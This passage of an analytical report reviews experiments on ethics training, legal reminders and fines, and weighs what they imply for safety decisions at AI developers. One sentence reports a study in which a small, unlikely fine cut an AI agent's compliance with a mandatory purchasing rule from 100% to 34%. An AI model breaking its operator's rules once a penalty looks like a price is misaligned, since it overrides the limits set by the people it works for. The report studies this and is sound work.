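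| Stronger incentives | Engineers with representative data responded most |

The reminder seems to have made engineers more careful without making their algorithms much fairer. This can happen if an algorithm underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, with individual errors that vary widely around that average. A more careful engineer may reduce the variation and make the algorithm more accurate overall, while still underestimating women's scores by the same average amount.

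Better data did more than either form of advice. It also made the engineers more willing to work, presumably because an extra hour achieved more. An individual engineer usually can't decide to collect better data, since that costs money and someone senior has to approve it. On this evidence, a company that wants fairer predictions should fund better data before reminders. The experiment tested one kind of bias in one task, and most participants had little work experience, so it is weaker evidence about how engineers decide to contain a dangerous model.

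More general moral reminders have a poor record of reducing cheating. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people did not cheat on a paid puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, while people who had recalled ten books did. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues published a replication in 2018, with 19 laboratories and 4,674 people in the main analysis. Participants with a chance to cheat claimed an average of 0.11 more solved puzzles after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

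A related finding, that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration before filling in a form rather than after, fared even worse. The five researchers who reported it, working with two colleagues, failed to replicate it in 2020. The journal retracted the original paper a year later, after outside analysts found strong evidence of fabricated data in one of the experiments. These results give an AI company little reason to expect much from asking staff to reread its values before a launch meeting. Cowgill and colleagues' reminder was at least about a specific fault that could be in the engineers' data.

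Ethical arguments can also change managers' decisions without clearly improving them. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) describes an experiment in which business decision-makers considered using AI for hiring or lending. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable were more likely to choose human review, even when the AI would have reduced disparities between groups. They also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, so it is hard to tell whether ethical or legal concerns changed their choice.

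### Securities exams and misconduct

The most encouraging evidence about conduct at work comes from finance. American investment advisers often qualify by passing an exam called the Series 66. Until the end of 2009, 80% of the exam covered rules and ethics, and 20% covered technical material such as the theory of capital markets. From 2010, each made up half.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (*Can ethics be taught?*, 2020) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which had more on rules and ethics, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. If 80 in every 10,000 advisers would otherwise commit misconduct in a given year, the older exam would reduce that to about 60. The data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives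 and advisers between 2007 and 2017, according to the researchers' essay in Word&Way, *Study Finds Ethics Can Be Taught*.

This study avoids the main weaknesses of the experiment with the ACM code. The advisers were doing their real jobs, they had money to gain from misconduct, and the sample was large enough to reveal a moderate effect. But nobody assigned the exams at random. Advisers who qualified before 2010 and those who qualified later entered the industry at different times, and comparing colleagues in the same office removes only some of the differences between the two groups. The study also compares advisers who studied more ethics with advisers who studied less, so it can't show what would happen to advisers who had studied none.

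It is uncertain how much of the benefit came from ethics. According to MIT Sloan, where Sutherland works, the rules and ethics section covers matters such as accepted and prohibited business practices, so advisers who studied it learned what could end their careers as well as what would hurt their clients. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam affected advisers' sense of acceptable conduct as well as their awareness of specific rules. One piece of evidence for this is that advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers caught up in scandals. But advisers who had learned only how to stay out of trouble might also leave, to protect their own reputations. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that training can make advisers both value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

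Both groups also worked under the same regulators, who could punish them. The study therefore supports adding ethics teaching to a system with sanctions, but it doesn't show that teaching would work as well without them.

Insurance Journal's *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2019) reports that advisers with no prior misconduct responded most to the exam's ethics content, while those who had committed misconduct or had worked in the industry for several years responded least or not at all. The people who decide whether to release an AI model usually have long careers behind them, so if they resemble the experienced advisers, ethics training would affect them least. A company might still benefit in the long run, as its newer staff rise to senior positions.

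### An ethics class and what students bought

Philosophers have had reason to doubt that teaching ethics changes behaviour. Schwitzgebel's (2013) review of the few direct studies, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found no overall effect on honesty in the laboratory or on donations to student charities, though he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion. His earlier work also suggested that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors. Philosophy professors were much more likely than their colleagues to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

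Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a better test with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). Some students read a ten-page article arguing against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a related video. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in what the students bought, while Cokelet and Singer expected a substantial one. The researchers had food receipts for 495 of the students.

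Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 included meat, a threshold meant to exclude snacks. The table compares the groups after the class. The effect size d is the difference between the groups divided by how much individuals typically vary, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The d for purchases is converted from the percentages.

| Outcome after the class | Charity group | Meat group | Effect size (d) |
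|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 29% | 43% | 0.35 |
| Agreed that they should feel guilty about eating it | 25% | 37% | 0.29 |
| Planned to choose other food when available | 37% | 42% | 0.16 |
| Share of purchases that contained meat | 52% | 45% | about 0.15 |

The class changed students' opinions roughly twice as much as it changed their plans or purchases, so judging it by opinions alone would overestimate its effect. The students' answers were also a poor guide to their own behaviour. Their opinion of factory-farmed meat accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how often they bought meat, and their stated plans accounted for only about 5%. Vignette experiments measure only what people say they would do, so their results may be a similarly poor guide to behaviour.

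The change was small but widespread. Only one student clearly switched from eating meat to buying only vegetarian food, and the rest of the decline came from many students buying somewhat less meat. The decline appeared to last at least several weeks. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer again found a reduction in a follow-up with 730 students (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*). They note that a separate team led by Jalil had reported a similar result in 2020.

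The voucher test in the 2020 experiment showed no effect. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with attractive vegan options, but students used only a third of them. In each group, 18 students bought a vegetarian or vegan meal with the voucher, about 10% of those who used it. The sample was small, and people may choose differently when treating themselves to a free lunch. The receipts cover many more purchases, but the researchers had not planned to analyze them because they did not know they would get the data, and they could not assign all the students at random.

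The teachers may have mattered as much as the arguments. Vegetarians taught all the discussions of meat, and some told their students they were vegetarian. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% under the least persuasive teaching assistant, about the same as in the charity group, to 59% under the most persuasive. If something similar happens in companies, employees will learn more about safety from a manager who has delayed a launch over it than from an online module.

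The charity class seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect on one question. Its article argued that people should give up luxuries and donate the money, but students who had read it were less inclined to plan on avoiding luxuries than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the demand, or realised how much they would have to give up. Buying a vegetarian sandwich costs almost nothing extra, whereas a safety measure that delays a product by weeks is more like giving up luxuries. The result for meat may therefore overstate what ethics training can achieve in an AI company.

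### What reviews of ethics courses have measured

Hundreds of studies have evaluated ethics courses, but few provide much evidence about conduct. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined results from 25 programmes and found a minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness. But a 2017 meta-analysis of courses for scientists, which covered 66 studies with about 10,000 participants, found sizeable benefits that had grown over the previous decade.

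Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that this later meta-analysis did not try to examine conduct, because almost all the underlying studies measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of standards. They consider much of the research on business and medical ethics courses poor as well, with weak results and unconvincing measures. The apparent advantage of the science courses may therefore be little evidence that scientists behave better, since teaching people a standard will naturally raise their scores on a test about it.

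A method that improves one outcome may not improve another. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which analysed 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, concludes that researchers should examine each learning outcome separately. In the meat experiment, a single average of the effects on opinions, plans and purchases would have hidden the drop from 0.35 to about 0.15. Averages across courses can mislead in the same way when most courses measured only knowledge or opinions.

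Most of this research is about students, which is another difficulty for companies that want to use it. *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026) notes that earlier reviews concentrated on academic education. In *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know*, Medeiros, Watts and colleagues add that official requirements for business ethics training rarely specify how or where to teach it, or what it should contain. A company can comply with such a requirement by buying a short online course and recording that all its staff completed it, without learning whether anyone acts differently. These records could still help the company in court, much as a safety office with no power could.

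### Why some training changed conduct

The results seem to depend more on whether participants had to engage with the material than on its length. Students who read a ten-page article and had to discuss its argument with others for 50 minutes changed what they bought. Engineers who received a technical guide on top of a reminder could skim the guide, and they mostly ignored it and did worse. The developers who read the ACM code had even less reason to engage with it, and their answers affected nobody.

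Relevance to a person's own decisions is a better explanation. The exam covered practices that advisers would encounter at work, and the class was about food that students bought several times a week. A general code for everyone in computing can't be so specific. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI ethics has the same difficulty, since developers have to work out for themselves what words such as "fairness" require. To be as relevant as the exam, training on safety reviews would have to cover cases like GPT-5.3-Codex, where a team must decide whether a safeguard applies when its tests are inconclusive.

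Timing also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker. Advisers took the exam near the start of their careers, before they had picked up bad habits from colleagues, and its effect persisted in later years. Engineers received the reminder about bias while they were still building their algorithms and could change them. Ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study often arrived too late to influence the design. Similarly, an engineer who completes a course just before a launch may recognise a problem but have no time to fix it.

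Most important for AI companies, the students and advisers whose conduct changed could act on their own, by buying a different lunch or declining to mislead a client. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that the business, not the developer, makes many of the ethical choices about software, such as whether to build a product at all. Deadlines also limit developers. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, 14 of the 22 developers who put release deadlines first said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations. Corrêa and colleagues quote an interviewee at a Finnish healthcare start-up who described the job as "to keep the project on schedule".

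Doctors also work under commercial pressure, but they have more support when they resist it. Mittelstadt contrasts them with AI developers, who have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first and no comparable system of professional accountability. A doctor who refuses a dangerous order can cite a duty that the employer did not create and cannot waive. The investment advisers had some of the same support because they worked in a licensed occupation with its own regulators. An AI engineer who learned the same lessons would have to rely on the company's goodwill or the limited protection of whistleblower laws.

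Ethics training works by increasing C in the inequality. But if a few executives decide what to release, teaching every engineer to care more may barely change C. Training those executives would be more direct, but they also see the full commercial cost of waiting. Nobody has measured whether any course could raise C above the $8 million needed in the worked example. None of the experiments described here took place at a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

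Trained employees without authority can still resign, as advisers did when their employers were hit by scandal. Kowaleski and colleagues found that such departures also predicted future scandals, so they might give outsiders an early warning. If AI staff behave similarly, ethics training could lead the most careful employees to leave a careless developer. Competitors might gain from hiring them, as Anthropic presumably did from hiring Jan Leike after he left OpenAI, but the developer they left would have fewer people willing to object to its next release.

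## Experiments on legal information and sanctions, compared with ethics

A weak penalty could make a company less careful if managers stop asking what is right once a fine exists. The inequality L + C > D leaves out this possibility because it adds legal exposure (L) to conscience (C) as if raising one left the other unchanged. Experiments can test whether penalties have this effect, and can compare legal threats with ethical arguments. The ACM's code of ethics made no detectable difference to developers' choices, so legal information would need only a small effect to do better.

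### Reminding managers of the law

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,245 managers at American health care, retail and transport companies with at least 50 employees. Everyone read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting from it. A control group then read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The others read one of four paragraphs about the law, chosen at random. All the managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year and how they would divide an AI budget.

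| What the paragraph described | Planned use of AI | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed federal law making companies disclose how their AI systems work and what harm they might do | Fell by 16% | Up 3 points |
| The plans of the industry's own regulator | Fell slightly, possibly by chance | Up 2.2 points |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | Fell at least as much as under the proposed law | Up 2.7 points |
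| California's data privacy law | Fell, but clearly only after adjusting for differences between managers and companies | No change |

All four paragraphs made managers rate safety as more important. Because the control group had also just read about safety, the legal paragraphs seem to have had more effect than an ethical reminder alone. But some managers may have responded to a fuller description of the danger rather than to the threat of punishment, since the paragraph on existing law also mentioned that careless use of AI could harm the public.

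That paragraph is the most interesting of the four because it described no change in the law. The companies were already liable for negligence and discrimination, but reminding managers of this was enough to make them plan to use less AI. The liability model assumes that a company knows its legal exposure and acts on it, but these managers apparently had not been thinking about theirs. OpenAI is presumably more aware of its exposure, since it faces dozens of lawsuits and has its own legal department.

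The budget results are harder to interpret as a gain for safety. On average, managers put 14.6% of the AI budget into strategy, or $146,000 of a $1 million budget. Reading about the proposed federal law added roughly $30,000 to that amount, most of it moved from the budgets for training employees to use AI and buying AI software. Managers who read about existing law or data privacy also planned to hire more managers.

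The survey defined strategy as making AI fit the company's overall business plans. In the published version of the research, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) describe spending on strategy as including ethical issues. The money could pay for working out which uses of AI are too dangerous, or for writing policies that look good to a regulator. Training employees less could even make a company's use of AI more dangerous. A serious response and symbolic compliance both begin with meetings and documents, so a survey of planned spending can't distinguish them.

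Legal information did not generally lead managers to leave ethics to the authorities. About 39% said that managers were primarily responsible for ethical issues with AI at their company, while 17% named the government and 4% the courts. The legal paragraphs mostly left these views unchanged, although the one about the industry's regulator made managers more likely to name the courts. In retail, managers who read about the proposed federal law cared less about privacy than the control group did, perhaps because they expected clear rules to settle the matter for them. But Lee and colleagues tested many outcomes in three industries, so a few surprising results could easily be due to chance.

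The fall in planned AI use came mainly from companies with annual revenue below $10 million. Larger companies responded most to the reminder of existing law, by giving more weight to privacy and planning to hire managers. A large AI developer is therefore unlikely to react as strongly as the average manager in this experiment.

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that it measured intentions, not behaviour. Participants spent about seven minutes on the survey and had no money at stake. As with the students who discussed eating meat, their opinions may have changed more than their conduct would.

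Another limitation is that these managers use AI and do not develop it. A hospital can reduce its legal exposure by not buying an AI system, but a company whose business is building AI models must delay a release, add a safeguard or accept the risk. The experiment didn't ask anyone to choose among those options.

### Ethical arguments that raise fears of lawsuits

An ethical argument can also influence people by making them worry about the law. In the experiment on AI for hiring and lending, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* compared managers who read no article with managers who read an opinion piece arguing either that algorithms can never be free of bias or that they may be less biased than the people they replace.

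| Article | Recommendation to adopt AI | Perceived chance of lawsuits or bad publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Bias is unavoidable | 0.28 lower | 0.19 higher |
| Algorithms may be less biased than people | 0.19 higher | 0.12 lower |

The figures are all small and are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Each article changed how likely managers thought a lawsuit or a scandal was, even though neither changed the law. The question combined lawsuits and scandals, so we can't tell how much of the worry was legal.

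Managers who rejected the algorithm chose the more unequal process, but they might still have reduced the risk of a lawsuit, because human judgments are harder to audit. A company concerned mainly with its legal defense might prefer the process that leaves less evidence, like the companies that avoided written reports on cyberattacks.

### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from nurseries in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late and a teacher had to wait with the child. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals at ten nurseries for four weeks. Six of the nurseries, chosen at random, then began to fine parents who were more than ten minutes late, and removed the fine twelve weeks later.

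| Average late arrivals per nursery each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six nurseries with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four nurseries without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two kinds of explanation. The moral one is that parents had felt bad about making a teacher wait, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy, even though the money went to the nursery's owner and not to her. The informational one is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the nursery would expel their child. The fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and removing it did not restore that uncertainty.

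The fine was also only 10 shekels, or about $2.70, when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour and the fine for illegal parking was 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have stopped parents from coming late altogether, so their result is a reason for caution only about weak penalties.

The evidence is a little less clear-cut than the published paper suggests. An early draft, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (1998), included an eleventh nursery, where late arrivals averaged 6.25 a week before the fine and 6.3 during it. The published paper leaves out two nurseries because of incomplete records, and this appears to be one of them. Including it would lower the average during the fine from 16.4 to 14.9, which is still almost double the starting level. The original data were also only weekly figures for each nursery, as Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) point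 out in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, so it is unclear whether many parents became slightly less punctual or a few began coming late almost every day.

Other researchers later described the nursery to people in an online survey and did not find the same result. Participants said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it was removed. They showed very little sign that the fine had weakened their moral reasons for being on time. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, gave similar results. But surveys are a weak test of this effect, because people may not foresee how a fine will change their feelings about being late. The original study measured real behaviour, but only in a handful of nurseries, so it would be unwise to assume either that fines usually backfire or that they never do.

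Something similar can happen in AI models. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that adding a $2,400 fine, unlikely to be imposed, to a mandatory purchasing rule cut one model's compliance from 100% to 34%, though five of the twelve models still complied every time.

For AI developers, the information explanation seems more relevant than the moral one. The low maximum penalty in SB 53 might reassure a company that had feared something worse. But the act does not set the limit on a developer's liability, since California has sued OpenAI under older laws. A developer's lawyers would also have estimated the worst outcome before the act existed, whereas the parents in Haifa could only guess.

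### Seeing an ethical choice as a business decision

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, studied a situation closer to that of a company with a safety promise. Participants imagined managing a factory that emitted polluting gas. Their industry had agreed to run equipment that cleaned the emissions, but running it was expensive, and each factory could save money by cheating. Some participants faced no penalty for breaking the agreement, while others faced a weak one, with a small fine and little chance of being caught.

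People facing the weak penalty were less likely to keep the agreement than people facing none. They were also more likely to describe the choice as a business decision, while those without a penalty more often saw an ethical one. Among people who saw a business decision, a stronger penalty increased cooperation. It made much less difference to people who saw an ethical one. A regulator could therefore get the worst result from a penalty just large enough to make managers treat a promise as a business decision, but too small to make keeping it profitable.

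The earlier safeguard shows how this could happen. It costs the developer $20 million and saves it $12 million in expected damages. Suppose the managers' conscience and public promise are together worth $9 million to them (C). They install the safeguard because its total value to them, $21 million, exceeds its cost. The state then introduces a $1 million fine that the company is certain to pay if it leaves the safeguard out. If the managers now treat the matter as a business decision and C falls to $5 million, the damages avoided, C and the avoided fine add up to only $18 million, so they leave the safeguard out. The fine would have to exceed $3 million for them to install it.

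Nobody has measured whether C falls like this at an AI company. It may start lower there, because executives who are comparing a safety review with a competitor's launch date already see a business decision. The ethics staff who avoided the word "ethics" in meetings thought their managers saw it that way. A penalty could still weaken the motives of engineers and safety researchers if the company starts to present their work as a way of avoiding fines. The experiments also put people in an imaginary factory for only a short time. Real managers have colleagues, customers and families who may go on seeing an ethical issue after the lawyers have estimated the penalty.

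### Threats and moral objections

*Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (Paternoster and Simpson, 1996) examined how fear of punishment and moral beliefs combine in decisions about corporate crime. Business-school students read descriptions of managers who could fix prices, pay a bribe, falsify sales figures or break pollution rules. The students said how likely they would be to do the same, how wrong they thought it was, and what punishment they would expect.

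The threat of punishment mattered mainly to students with weak moral objections. Those who thought the act was seriously wrong were unlikely to commit it whatever the expected penalty. On this evidence, a sanction has little effect on conscientious managers but can restrain less conscientious ones, which is a more hopeful result than the nursery study's. However, the researchers did not vary the students' moral views at random, so those with strong objections may have differed from the others in other ways. The students also reported intentions rather than actual behavior, and few people expect to pay a bribe before they have a strong reason to.

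Most safety decisions at AI companies are less clear-cut than bribery. A manager can believe that careful testing matters and still think a particular three-week review is excessive. If moral objections to skipping the review are mild, the threat of a penalty should make more difference than it does for an act almost everyone condemns. Even strong objections among junior researchers will not replace a sanction if the executives who approve the release don't share them.

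Tax and fee collection allows a cleaner test, because authorities can send different letters to randomly chosen people and see who pays. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2013) reports such an experiment with about 50,000 people in Austria suspected of not paying the television licence fee. Receiving any letter made people much more likely to pay. Warning of a high risk of detection increased payment further, but appealing to morality did not.

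This is one of the few direct comparisons that measure real conduct, and the threat clearly worked better than the moral appeal. But a sentence in a letter from a fee collector is a very weak moral appeal. The letter also told people they were being watched, so even the moral version hinted at enforcement. The class on eating meat gave its ethical argument far more time. It would be more informative to compare a serious course on AI safety with a serious threat of punishment, preferably among people who decide whether to release models. None of the studies described here did this.

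### Programmes based on values or compliance

Companies usually combine rules and ethics. Many large American companies have a programme that includes a code of conduct, training, a hotline for reporting problems and penalties for breaking the rules. Compliance-based programmes emphasise detecting and punishing violations, while values-based ones emphasise shared principles and employees' own judgment.

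In *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), Treviño, Weaver and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. They asked what employees thought their company's ethics and compliance programme was for, and compared the answers with outcomes such as how much misconduct employees saw and whether they would tell managers bad news. Outcomes were best where employees thought the programme was about values. Programmes that employees thought were about compliance also did some good, and the two approaches worked well together.

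The finding most relevant to legal defensibility is that employees gave the worst reports where they believed the programme existed to protect top management from blame. Researchers at an AI company may be slower to report a failed test if they think its safety review records exist to protect the chief executive, even if those records are excellent. Meta's lawyers might have had that effect on its researchers.

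The study also found that formal features such as codes and hotlines mattered less than whether employees saw that leaders cared about ethics, that the company treated people fairly, and that it rewarded good conduct and punished bad. Punishment was therefore part of the values-based approach, because employees do not believe in principles that a successful colleague can ignore without being punished.

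Tyler and Blader (2005), in *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?*, reached a similar conclusion from two surveys, one of them among corporate bankers. They compared employees' expectations of monitoring, rewards and punishments with their belief that their employer's rules were legitimate and fit their own values. Both were linked to following the rules, but the belief was linked more strongly. Employees who felt that their company treated them fairly were also more likely to accept its rules.

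Neither set of surveys establishes causation. An employee who likes the company may credit it with good motives, overlook misconduct and claim to follow every rule. A company with little misconduct can also focus on talking about values, while one recovering from a scandal needs more monitoring. The securities exam study is stronger on this point because it used records of actual misconduct.

Following the rules is also a limited goal, because better compliance makes a company's safety framework more effective but not more demanding, and the company can rewrite the framework. Employees who fully accepted Anthropic's safety policy as legitimate would, in January 2026, have followed a version that implied a pause, and by March would have followed one that no longer did.

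### What works against corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on whether laws, punishments and regulators' actions reduce offending by companies and their managers. Single measures had mixed results, and many of the effects were small. Combinations, such as inspections together with penalties and advice on how to comply, had a clearer deterrent effect.

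Mixed results do not prove that a single measure is useless. Regulators tend to inspect and punish the companies that already behave worst, which can make enforcement look ineffective. Inspections also uncover offences that would otherwise stay hidden, so recorded offending may rise while actual offending falls. Choosing companies at random would avoid these problems, but few studies in this field could do so.

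The review's findings are nevertheless consistent with Shavell's argument for using liability and regulation together, and with the study of pulp mills. California's fines, Illinois's audits and ordinary suits for damages could form such a combination for AI. If AI developers resemble other companies, the combination should deter more than any one of these measures alone, though most of the offences in the review were breaches of government-written rules.

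The table compares the studies and how well their results apply to AI developers.

| Study | Treatment or comparison | Population | Outcome | Effect | Relevance to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Information about one of four kinds of law | 1,245 US managers | Stated priorities and plans | Safety rated higher; planned AI use down 16% under a proposed general law | Limited: they use AI, and smaller companies drove the fall |
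| *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* | Articles on algorithmic bias | About 500 US adults with management experience | Recommendations and expected lawsuits | Small changes in both | Moderate: ethical arguments may raise legal fears there too |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | A small fine for lateness | Parents at 10 Israeli nurseries | Actual late arrivals | Roughly doubled | Low: companies have lawyers and face larger penalties |
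| Tenbrunsel and Messick | No penalty, or a weak or strong one | People playing factory managers | Keeping an industry agreement | Weak penalty reduced cooperation | Moderate: similar promise, but an imaginary company |
| Paternoster and Simpson | Expected punishment and moral objections | Business-school students | Stated intention to offend | Threats mattered mainly when objections were weak | Moderate: similar pressures, but clearer wrongs |
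| Fellner and colleagues | Threatening or moral letters | About 50,000 suspected non-payers in Austria | Actual payment | Threat helped; moral appeal added nothing | Low: households paying a small fee |
| Treviño and colleagues | Perceived purpose of ethics programmes | Over 10,000 employees at six US companies | Reported conduct and openness | Values best; protecting management worst | Fairly high for staff, lower for executives |
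| Tyler and Blader | Fear of sanctions or belief in the rules | Bankers and other employees | Reported rule-following | Stronger link with belief in the rules | Moderate: developers can change their own rules |
| Simpson and colleagues | Laws, penalties and regulators' actions | Companies and managers in earlier research | Corporate offending | Mixed alone, clearer in combination | Moderate: few AI rules yet come with inspections |
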